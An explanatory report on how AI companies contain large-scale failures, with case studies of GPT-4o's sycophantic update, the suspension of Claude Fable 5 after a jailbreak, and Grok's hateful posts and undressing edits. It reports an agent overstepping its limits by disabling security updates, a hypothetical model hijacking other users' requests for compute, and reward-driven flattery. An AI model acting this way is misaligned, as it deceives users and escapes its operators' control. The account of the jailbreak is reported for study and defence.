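# How AI and robotics companies respond when their products malfunction or are taken over at scale

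## What a company has to do when its AI product fails everywhere at once

Incident response is the work of preparing for, detecting, stopping, repairing and reporting a harmful event in a system. Computer security teams developed it for stolen passwords, viruses and failed servers. Companies that make chatbots, coding assistants, driverless cars and household robots now need it too, and their work is harder because a single fault can reach every customer within the same hour.

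An AI product can fail everywhere at once because its customers share so much of it. All users of a chatbot send their questions to copies of one model. The copies have identical weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model answers, so a flaw in the weights is present in every copy. The developer also begins each conversation with the same system prompt, the instructions a model receives before any user's message, so one bad line there changes the product for everyone. The copies usually run in a cloud service on which other companies have built applications, and those applications stop working when the service does. Vehicles and robots can also fail together because of remote updates. A company's fleet is all the machines it can update or command from a distance, and the channel that carries a repair to the whole fleet can carry a faulty update, or an attacker's, just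 as quickly.

The precedents for this kind of failure come from ordinary software. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) cites the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders hijacked a software company's update process and sent malicious code to thousands of users. It also cites Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of a glitch in its own software.

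### Three kinds of incident

A company's response should depend partly on how the failure began. A malfunction is harmful behaviour caused by the developer's own mistake, such as a bad update, rather than by an outside attacker. Galactica, Meta's language model for scientific writing, is a clear example. It produced falsehoods, and Meta took it down after three days.

A system is compromised when an outsider gains the power to read, change or command it without permission. An AI agent is a model that carries out a series of actions with tools, such as running code or using websites, to reach a goal. In joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and five other security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom describe a company that leaves its purchasing to an agent. In their example, an attacker breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits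 the agent's access rights, rewrites contracts and approves payments.

In a control incident, an agent breaks the limits set for it by taking significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take. The same six agencies give the example of an agent told to keep a system running as much of the time as possible, which turns off security updates because they involve restarts. If the operator's rules require those updates, the agent has broken its limits although nobody attacked it.

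Some classifications have only two categories. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that serves the US intelligence agencies, divides AI incidents into intentional ones, such as corrupting a model's training data, and unintentional ones, which include unauthorised decisions and user error. A separate category for agents is useful because the remedies differ. After a bad update, the company can restore the previous version, and after an intrusion, it can lock the intruder out. An agent that oversteps its limits may be running the right version with valid passwords, and in that case the company has to remove the agent's access or stop it.

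A company may not know at first what kind of incident it is facing. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which, starting at 1 a.m., about 15% of a model's answers are unrelated to the questions. By 5 a.m., the night team concludes that someone has hacked the service, and it shuts the model down. The team later discovers that the model itself had hijacked other users' requests to gain computing power for a task one user had given it.

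### The response cycle

The usual reference for the steps of incident response is Special Publication 800-61 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), now in its third revision. The 2012 edition described a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. That cycle suited a time when teams usually finished within a day or two. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the new edition, notes that recovery now often takes weeks or months and divides the work into six functions. Preparation consists of govern, identify and protect, and the response consists of detect, respond and recover. The new edition also advises that teams should often share what they learn immediately instead of waiting until the end.

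The NIST guidance covers only cybersecurity events. It defines an incident as something that endangers information or a system "without lawful authority", or that violates the law or a security policy. A developer's own update that makes a chatbot give dangerous advice may fall outside this definition, since no one broke in and the servers still work. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, discussed possible changes at a workshop in May 2026, but still only for cybersecurity incidents. The guidance's steps apply well enough to other AI failures, and O'Brien and colleagues modelled their process for AI developers on the 2012 edition.

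Nelson and colleagues recommend preparing a written policy that names the roles with authority to disconnect or shut down equipment. They note that senior leaders may reserve the largest decisions, such as closing a critical service. That arrangement fails if the leaders are asleep when a decision is needed. In the night-time story, the head of the security team acts alone because the company's plan had already given them the authority. Saul (2026), who manages the incident response team for customers of Amazon Web Services, advises companies to work out in advance what they can isolate without breaking the live product, and what would happen if they did nothing. Rehearsals also help. SecurityWeek reported that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency held one at a Microsoft site in Virginia, where more than 50 experts from government and industry practised for AI security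 incidents.

Detection starts with monitoring, but a company should also take outside reports seriously, because users may notice a fault before an alarm goes off. Agents can lengthen the time to detect, which is the interval between the start of harm and its discovery. In the purchasing example, the attacker works under the agent's identity, so the logs show a trusted system making approved payments. Automatic alarms with a low threshold produce false alarms that staff learn to ignore, or shut down a healthy product, but a high threshold misses real harm.

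Containment means stopping the harm from continuing or spreading, before its cause is repaired. Time to contain is the time from discovery until the harm is contained. Nelson and colleagues warn that a team which checks only the systems it knows to be affected may let the incident continue elsewhere. They also warn that delaying containment to watch an attacker and gather evidence, though tempting, is dangerous because the attacker may reach more systems in the meantime. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, suggests stopping an agent while keeping the evidence by cancelling its credentials, cutting its outgoing connections, freezing its task queue, and preserving its logs and memory.

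Removing the cause, which Nelson and colleagues call eradication, means deleting malicious code, closing breached accounts and fixing the weaknesses that let the attacker in. A fault inside a model takes longer to fix, because developers may have to train the model further to suppress a behaviour, then test whether the repair holds and whether it has created new problems. The survey of agent attacks recommends turning each incident into a permanent test that later versions must pass.

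To restore service, the team checks its backups before using them, brings essential services back in the right order and watches the restored system for signs of trouble. O'Brien and colleagues recommend an extremely high bar for bringing back a model that has shown it can cause a catastrophe, ideally with outside testers involved. They warn that promises of minimum uptime in ordinary contracts can push a developer to restore a model before it is safe, so they suggest writing exceptions into the contract.

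Reporting begins long before the end of the response, although most lists put it last. Nelson and colleagues separate formal notice to affected customers, partners and regulators from public statements, and both from coordinating the people doing the repair. Time to notify is the time between discovering the incident and telling those affected, and the law sets deadlines for some notices. At the end, the team writes an after-action report on the incident, the response and the lessons. A post-incident report is the company's published account of what happened, why, and what it changed.

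The company also needs to tell other developers about the failure, since their models may have the same weakness. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes formal reports to a government body from the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments. According to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), that exchange works poorly at present, and when one organisation discovers a failure, the others often don't learn of it until it happens again. Three of that paper's twelve authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers.

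### Means of containment, from mild to drastic

When O'Brien and colleagues wrote in September 2023, very little public work dealt with what developers should do once a dangerous model was in use. They called ways of restricting such a model "deployment corrections" and listed options from blocking individual users to destroying the model. The idea has since spread, and *Beyond Training* (2026) calls for AI platforms to have documented procedures for slowing access, suspending a customer, retiring a model version with notice and, in a catastrophe, shutting down the platform.

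The mildest step is to restrict some users. A company can block accounts that misuse the model, cap the number of requests per hour, or admit only customers on an approved list. Blocking an account affects only its owner, unless the owner is a business whose own users then lose the service too. A cap slows everyone and can stall automated work. An approved list lets customers such as emergency services keep using the model while everyone else waits.

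A developer can switch off a feature or tool and leave the rest of the product running. It might filter out certain answers, stop the model from browsing the web, or shorten its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. This still disrupts customers whose own products depend on what was removed. For example, requests longer than the new context window fail.

Credential revocation means cancelling the passwords, keys or tokens through which a system or attacker acts. It works for both hijacked and overreaching agents because it removes their access without changing the model. Legitimate programs that use the same key also stop working until their owners install a new one. A company can cancel only the keys it knows about, so Saul wants companies to catalogue, before anything goes wrong, every key and service account that an AI system uses.

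Rollback replaces a faulty version of a model or program with an earlier one. Users keep a working service but lose the newer version's improvements, and applications tuned to the new model may behave differently on the old one. The older version may also have the same fault, so in the night-time story the company refuses to bring back earlier models until it has tested them for it.

Withdrawing a model from all users can break the applications that depend on it and send customers to competitors, and in some industries it could lead to deaths. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours for toxic output, and Meta withdrew Galactica almost as quickly, but neither had been available long enough for many others to build on it. O'Brien and colleagues fear that companies will hesitate longer over a model that thousands of businesses use. They propose that companies agree on a fallback with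 customers in advance, such as an older model, ordinary software or human operators. Such an agreement would be of little use to a hospital that has let its manual procedures lapse.

Besides withdrawing a model, a developer can quarantine its weights so that nobody can run them, or delete them. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) allows for a system that has escaped human control to survive during containment, provided it can no longer operate freely by the time recovery begins. During quarantine, users lose the product and any specialised versions that depend on it. Deletion makes that loss permanent and may destroy evidence that investigators need.

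These measures work only while the company controls access. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can copy them to a private computer, where the developer cannot restrict or shut down the model. The same is true of stolen weights. O'Brien and colleagues therefore leave open models out of their framework and call such restrictions on them "largely unenforceable". Cloud companies could shut down copies that they host, which is a partial remedy because running a large model for many people usually requires their data centres. Companies also cannot send a repair or an order to stop to a robot or car that is offline, so it keeps running the faulty version until it reconnects or its owner learns of the fault and switches it off.

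### What each hour costs

In a hypothetical case, a chatbot gives 100 million answers a day, spread evenly over 24 hours, and a faulty update makes 0.1% of them harmful. That is 100,000 harmful answers a day, or about 4,167 an hour. If the company takes six hours to detect the fault and two more to contain it, the chatbot gives about 33,000 harmful answers in that time.

| Time to detect | Time to contain | Harmful answers | Saving |
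|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 2 hours | 33,333 | none |
| 3 hours | 2 hours | 20,833 | 12,500 |
| 6 hours | 1 hour | 29,167 | 4,167 |
| 3 hours | 1 hour | 16,667 | 16,667 |

Halving the time to detect the fault prevents three times as many harmful answers as halving the time to contain it, because detection took three times as long. Detection may also be harder to speed up. In the night-time story, an automatic shutdown begins when users mark more than 3% of answers as unsatisfactory, so a fault that spoils one answer in a thousand would never trigger it. Before it has a full remedy, the company can still reduce the harm by switching off the faulty feature for some users. If it does this for half of them at the moment of discovery, the two hours of containment produce 4,167 harmful answers instead of 8,333, the same reduction as containing the whole fault in one hour.

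The table omits how long the company takes to notify users, because a prompt warning cannot reduce the number of harmful answers already given. A warning can still reduce the damage, since a user who was told the wrong drug dose by the chatbot may not have taken it yet and will learn of the mistake only if the company contacts them.

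## Withdrawing a model: GPT-4o in 2025 and Claude Fable 5 in 2026

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, and the chatbot began to flatter its users and agree with them too readily, a fault researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI's own training had caused the malfunction, and the company restored the previous version about five days after the update first reached users. In June 2026 Anthropic cut off every customer from Claude Fable 5 three days after launching it. Anthropic withdrew the model because of a US government order, not a malfunction, and restored access about 18 days later.

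### What the GPT-4o update changed

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the fault. In a longer report, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. It wrote that the updated model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report that a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations to celebrate hunger pangs and dizziness, and ChatGPT wrote them.

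OpenAI trains its updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to prompts, reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Each signal stands for a quality OpenAI wants, such as accuracy, safety or popularity with users, and the balance among them shapes the finished model.

The April update combined several changes that OpenAI hoped would make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This feedback is useful in training because a thumbs-down usually marks a bad answer, but users sometimes favour an answer because it agrees with them. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The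 company published no measurements to support this explanation.

### Why the tests passed it

Before release, OpenAI tested the changes separately and then together. The combined model generally did well on offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes questions about suicide and health. None of the tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying users' emotional reliance on the model, but that research was not yet part of the release process.

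OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing their reactions with those of people using the old one. Those who tried the update seemed to like it.

Some of the staff who try out each model by hand said that the updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about the change in its tone and style, although nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against favourable numbers and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

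The A/B test was badly suited to detecting sycophancy because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' ratings and then judged it partly by users' ratings. A model that has learned to win approval through flattery will do well in a trial that measures approval. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes this pattern, in which a model exploits the quirks of its raters instead of giving better answers. A larger but similar trial would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong result. To detect sycophancy, a developer needs a measure that does not depend on whether the user is pleased. For example, the developer could show the model a plan with a known flaw, tell it that the user loves the plan, and check whether it still points out the flaw.

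Human testers offer a separate but imprecise check. OpenAI gave no figures for how often its testers feel uneasy about an update that turns out to be harmless, so outsiders cannot tell how many good releases the company would delay if it acted on every such feeling.

### Five days from release to rollback

OpenAI released the update over two days and then watched how people used it. By Sunday the company had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended.

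| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the release |
| Sunday 27 April | Recognised the fault and, late that night, changed the system prompt |
| Monday 28 April | Began restoring the previous version |
| Tuesday 29 April | Finished the rollback, after about 24 hours, and published its first account |
| Friday 2 May | Published its longer report |

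OpenAI did not give a time for the first complaint in either of its accounts. The company detected the fault about three days after the first release on Thursday. It then began containing the fault within hours, because a developer can change a system prompt without replacing the model. OpenAI said the new instructions removed much of the harm, but the tendency to flatter remained in the model's weights. At xAI, the system prompt itself caused a fault in the chatbot Grok.

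The rollback took longer, even though OpenAI already had the older model. The company said it needed the 24 hours to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. It was moving a very large number of people to another version while they were using the product, and a mistake could have caused an outage.

OpenAI did not notify users of the update because it expected the effects to be subtle. A copy of its first account on the company's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), is dated 29 April, two days after OpenAI recognised the fault. In it, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The software developer Willison (2025) called it "relatively thin". OpenAI's report of 2 May described the training and the failed tests. Willison (2025) much preferred this report and compared it to a good engineering report on an outage.

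Neither account says how many people received harmful answers or mentions contacting anyone who might have acted on one. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a critical commentary, cites press stories about people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced. Its author thought the April update had made this problem much worse, but noted that such cases had begun earlier and that their frequency was unknown. The rollback therefore removed the update's contribution, but how much harm remained was still unknown.

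OpenAI also changed its rules for releasing models. It committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception, invented facts, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, even if the A/B test looks good and the only evidence of a problem is a rough measure or a tester's judgement. It began adding sycophancy tests to the release process. For some updates, it planned an "alpha" trial in which volunteers would give direct feedback before launch, because they can explain what bothers them in a way that a thumbs-up button does not allow. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

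### The order that took Fable 5 offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. Mythos 5 is unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, so Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive work. The safeguards on Fable 5, the public version, included classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look like help with a cyberattack. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026) notes that customers could use Fable 5 the same day through Anthropic's service and through Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud platforms.

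Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, set off the events that followed. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on Thursday 11 June. He was concerned that users could jailbreak the new models, which means getting round their safeguards with specially worded prompts. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

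The two sides describe the next day differently. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official said the government spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said officials called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave it 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" that they did not explain. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

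The order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, quotes its central demand that Anthropic obtain a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. This covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic explained that it closed both models to everyone, including Americans, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

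Lutnick acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, describes this as the department's first use of the law's power over emerging technologies. In his letter, Lutnick mentioned the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Export control experts questioned his authority because customers use these models remotely and the regulations do not control remote access.

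Accounts differ on whether Anthropic could have avoided the order. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reported that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had not refused to resolve the issue. Anthropic also said the government had explicitly approved the launch, while officials accused it of failing to honour a recent executive order on cybersecurity. Much of this comes from unnamed people with an interest in the outcome. In both accounts, Anthropic considered the weakness minor. It kept Fable 5 online until the order came.

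### How dangerous the jailbreak was

Anthropic had warned at launch that probably no developer could make a model immune to jailbreaks. It distinguished narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a wide range of harmful abilities. Anthropic thought Amazon had found a narrow one, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws.

Anthropic later gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones, including its own Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it listed could also produce the same exploit demonstration. If these results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep the techniques in Amazon's report from attackers, who could have used another model.

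Anthropic ran these tests itself, but some outside experts agreed with its conclusion. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any normal defender would ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

Officials also suspected that a group with links to China had already used the jailbreak, according to a Semafor report cited by Nolan, though Semafor could not establish what evidence the officials had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos in their talks. An attack by such a group would have been a much stronger reason for the order than Amazon's demonstration, but the public evidence does not show that one took place.

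### What customers heard and what they used instead

In a statement published on the day of the order, Anthropic told customers that it was disabling both models, that the government had given no details of its concern, and that all its other models would keep working. It apologised for the disruption, called the order a misunderstanding and gave no date for the models' return.

Customers could go back to an older model such as Opus 4.8, but Anthropic had no equally capable model to offer the public. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in the United Kingdom had been using Fable 5 before the shutdown. French politicians took the shutdown as proof that a country relying on American AI could lose it overnight. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised AI developers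 and their customers to consider whether they needed controls to determine their users' nationality. A developer with such controls might be able to obey a similar order without cutting off everyone.

### What had to change before Fable 5 returned

Anthropic needed either a licence or the withdrawal of the controls. It pointed out that governments had no agreed standard for when a jailbreak requires action, so the two sides had to negotiate what would be enough. Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June. On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 was available again the next day.

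During the talks, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the method in Amazon's report. The company said the classifier blocked that method in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic also said that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. That finding makes weakness in the original safeguards a less likely reason for the shutdown, but the public has only Anthropic's account of it.

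The government also obtained promises from Anthropic. In a letter quoted in The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, another Reuters report, Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick said his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. He did not say whether the classifier or the promises had mattered more.

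Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would rate how much more a jailbreak lets a user do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's tests, Amazon's jailbreak would score very low on the first measure. A shared scale could prevent some arguments like the one in June, but the companies writing it sell the models whose jailbreaks it would rate, and a government may not accept their scores.

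Customers got back a slightly different product. The new classifier blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and each blocked request went to Opus 4.8, with a notice to the user. Until 7 July, subscribers could spend only half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5, and after that they had to pay with usage credits. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* reported that the model's debugging score fell from 86.2 to 25.9 in tests by a group called BridgeMind, which blamed requests falling back to Opus 4.8. Nobody has independently verified those scores.

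### Authority, evidence and cost

OpenAI had full authority to release the GPT-4o update, which it did despite its testers' doubts, and to withdraw it. Anthropic shut off Fable 5 itself, but it did so under threat of criminal and civil penalties and could not reverse the decision alone.

OpenAI and the US government both acted on incomplete evidence. OpenAI began its rollback in response to user feedback and internal signals, before it fully understood the cause of the problem. This was reasonable because users lost only a few days' worth of improvements. The government acted about a day after Amazon's warning, on evidence that Anthropic said it had received only verbally. A credible threat of serious cyberattacks can justify acting before the facts are clear, but a full withdrawal calls for stronger evidence than a rollback does. The government has not published its own assessment to compare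 with Anthropic's tests.

Anthropic disabled its models in less than five hours, whereas OpenAI's rollback took about 24 hours. It was easier for Anthropic to act quickly because it did not have to put another model in Fable 5's place. But its customers went without the company's most capable public model for 18 days, and those whose work depended on it had to find their own substitute.

The suspension also affected who decides on later releases. An administration official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the government first. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models but wants a law setting out a fair and transparent process. Later in June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to extensive safety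 testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

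## Grok: changed instructions, offensive posts and sexualised images

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now called SpaceXAI. It has its own website and app, and an account on Musk's social network X that replies publicly to users who mention it. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt for a failure of that account in May 2025, and a faulty update for another in July. Around the following new year, Grok edited photographs to undress people at users' request, and the company put much of the blame on the users.

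Grok posts publicly on X, so outsiders could see each of these faults almost at once, and could copy and count the bad replies. GPT-4o's flattery appeared in private conversations, and OpenAI took about three days to recognise it. Public posting also adds to the harm, because a faked photograph of someone who has never used the chatbot can reach that person's friends and colleagues.

### The unauthorised change of May 2025

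On 14 May 2025, Grok began adding claims about "white genocide" in South Africa to replies on unrelated subjects. The term refers to a conspiracy theory about the mass killing of white people. Neowin (2025) reports that the change behind these replies happened at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. In a statement carried by IT-Online, xAI said that someone had modified the bot's prompt on X without authorisation. The company said the new text "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and violated its internal policies and "core values".

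xAI published this explanation on 16 May, according to The Decoder (2025). It reversed the change but did not say when, so nobody outside the company can calculate how long containment took. It also left some of Grok's behaviour unexplained. Grok had questioned the historical consensus on the number of people killed in the Holocaust, and The Decoder noted that xAI had not clarified whether the same change was responsible.

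The company did not name the person who made the change. When users asked Grok about it, its replies described an instruction to treat the story as real and to mention it even in answers to unrelated questions. Those replies are weak evidence, because chatbots often produce false explanations of their own behaviour.

xAI did admit that the person had got round its existing review of prompt changes. The admission is more useful than a name would have been, because it means that one employee could rewrite the instructions behind every reply Grok gave on X. It had also happened before. In February 2025 Grok had briefly censored some sources, and xAI had blamed an unauthorised change then too, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* pointed out. A rogue employee may explain one incident. Two in about three months suggest that the company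 had done too little to separate its staff from the live product, and that is the company's own fault, whoever typed the words.

xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, so that anyone could comment on each change. It said it would add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without a review. It also said it was setting up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems had missed.

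### Sixteen hours in July 2025

On 4 July, Musk announced that Grok had improved "significantly" (Maginative, 2025). At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday 7 July, xAI updated some of the code that runs before the Grok bot on X writes a reply. Grok then praised Adolf Hitler, made generalisations about people with Jewish surnames and spread other antisemitic ideas, according to The Hill's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy*.

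Users seem to have alerted xAI to the problem. In its first statement, on Tuesday 8 July, xAI said it could identify problems quickly "thanks to the millions of users on X", according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). The company began deleting the posts and said it had acted to block hate speech before Grok could post it. It then stopped Grok's public replies. People could still talk to the chatbot privately, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*.

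The update was live for 16 hours, so it ended at about 3 p.m. Pacific time on Tuesday. xAI did not say when its staff first learned of the posts, so it is unclear whether they were slow to notice the fault or slow to act on it.

xAI apologised on Saturday 12 July and gave a fuller explanation. The update had brought back what it called "deprecated instructions", meaning old ones that it no longer intended to use, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). These made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones, so the bot picked up the views of the people it was answering. xAI said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". It removed the old code, reorganised the rest of the system and promised to publish the bot's new prompt.

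Musk gave different explanations. On 9 July he said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". On the day of the apology, he wrote in a post reproduced by Maginative that hours of work on the system prompt had not fixed Grok's political leanings. He blamed "too much garbage" in the foundation model, the underlying language model that xAI had just said was not at fault.

Both accounts may be partly right. The old instructions could have triggered the posts that day, while the model's training made it prone to writing them. If so, removing the code would stop these posts but leave the tendency in the weights, as OpenAI's emergency prompt did with GPT-4o. Leaving private chat running was also safe only if xAI was right that the fault lay in the X bot's code.

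### Whether the May promises helped in July

xAI had about seven weeks between its May statement and the July update to put its promises into effect. It kept the one that outsiders could check most easily, and posted its system prompts on GitHub. But this could hardly have prevented the July failure. By xAI's account, the update added the old instructions unexpectedly, and a company cannot publish instructions that it does not know it is using.

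The promised review of prompt changes was more relevant to the problem. xAI did not describe the July update as unauthorised, and its staff had changed the code around the prompt, not the prompt itself. Reviewers may have approved the update without noticing what it did, or the new checks may not have covered that code. A review of the prompt's wording alone would miss this kind of fault. xAI could have caught it by testing the whole bot, with every instruction it would receive in use, on a sample of recent X posts, including extremist ones.

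The monitoring team should have made the most difference. The update went live late at night in California, when a company most needs people on shift, but it ran until the following afternoon. xAI has not shown that the team was working by then.

Later reporting raises doubts about whether xAI had enough staff for the job. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites internal documents according to which Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Three people working 40 hours each can cover at most 120 of the 168 hours in a week. The monitoring team may have been a separate group, so the figure does not prove that xAI broke its promise. It does suggest that the company assigned few people to safety for a product with an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year.

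### Undressing people on request

On X, a user could reply to someone's photograph and ask Grok to put the person in a bikini, and Grok would post the altered picture publicly. Journalists had reported such requests in May 2025, and by late December the requests had become a craze. Grok was doing what users asked, so xAI had to decide which requests it should refuse. No faulty update had caused the problem, so the company had no obvious earlier version to restore.

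Researchers could measure the problem because so much of it was public. Paul Bouchaud of AI Forensics, a Paris non-profit, studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* (2026) reported that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire". Of these, 81% showed people who appeared to be women, and 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger.

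The figure for young people is uncertain because Google's Gemini model estimated the ages, and such estimates are least reliable for people close to 18. Vergnolle cites a much larger number, at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The two figures are hard to compare because one is a share of a one-week sample and the other is a total for the platform. The descriptions also differ, and a picture of a teenager in a swimsuit is not always illegal.

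xAI was slow to treat this as an incident. Musk was laughing at a picture of himself in a bikini until 3 January, when he abruptly changed his tone, according to Kotaku. X then warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. A threat to punish users later does not stop the next image, and Grok was still producing thousands of sexualised images an hour on 5 and 6 January.

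### What each restriction stopped

The first restriction came on Friday 9 January, about two weeks after the start of the period Bouchaud studied. Grok began telling most users on X that they needed a paid subscription to create or edit images. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) noted that the separate Grok app still made images for non-subscribers. The message was misleading even on X, where Kotaku found that non-subscribers could still edit an image by clicking a button on it or, in the phone app, by pressing and holding it.

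Requiring payment can reduce the number of images and make abusers easier to trace, because the company has their payment details. But it doesn't protect a victim whose abuser subscribes. *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) quotes critics who called the change "insulting" and "not effective". xAI could have switched off the editing of uploaded photographs for everyone while it built a filter, though this would have disappointed users with harmless requests.

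On Wednesday 14 January X announced further restrictions. Its safety team said it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into "revealing clothing such as bikinis", including for paying subscribers, DW reported. X limited all image creation through the account to subscribers. It also announced geoblocking (refusing requests based on the user's location) to comply with local laws.

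Testers found gaps in the new restriction within a day. On Thursday afternoon, The Washington Times (2026) found that free users could still change images with the edit button. TechSpot (2026) also cited reports that the restriction was easy to bypass.

Grok's own website had weaker protections than X. In WIRED's *Elon Musk’s Grok ‘Undressing’ Problem Isn’t Fixed*, Bouchaud said his group could still create photorealistic nudity there "in ways that Grok on X cannot". WIRED's reporters used free accounts in the United Kingdom and the United States to remove the clothing from pictures of two men. The restrictions did have an effect, since some other users complained that they could no longer make the images they used to make. X was the more closely watched service, and public pressure may explain why it was better protected.

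In March xAI limited Grok's image generator on the website and app to paying subscribers. Reuters found in its own tests that Grok would still produce sexualised images of people even when the user explicitly said that those people had not consented, according to CNA's October article *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*. Such tests can show that a filter fails, but not how often, or how far the total number of images fell after January.

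### xAI's defence

xAI disclosed more than it might have. In both 2025 incidents it gave the time of the harmful change and a cause within days, and in May it volunteered that someone had got round its review process. It also published prompts that many companies keep private.

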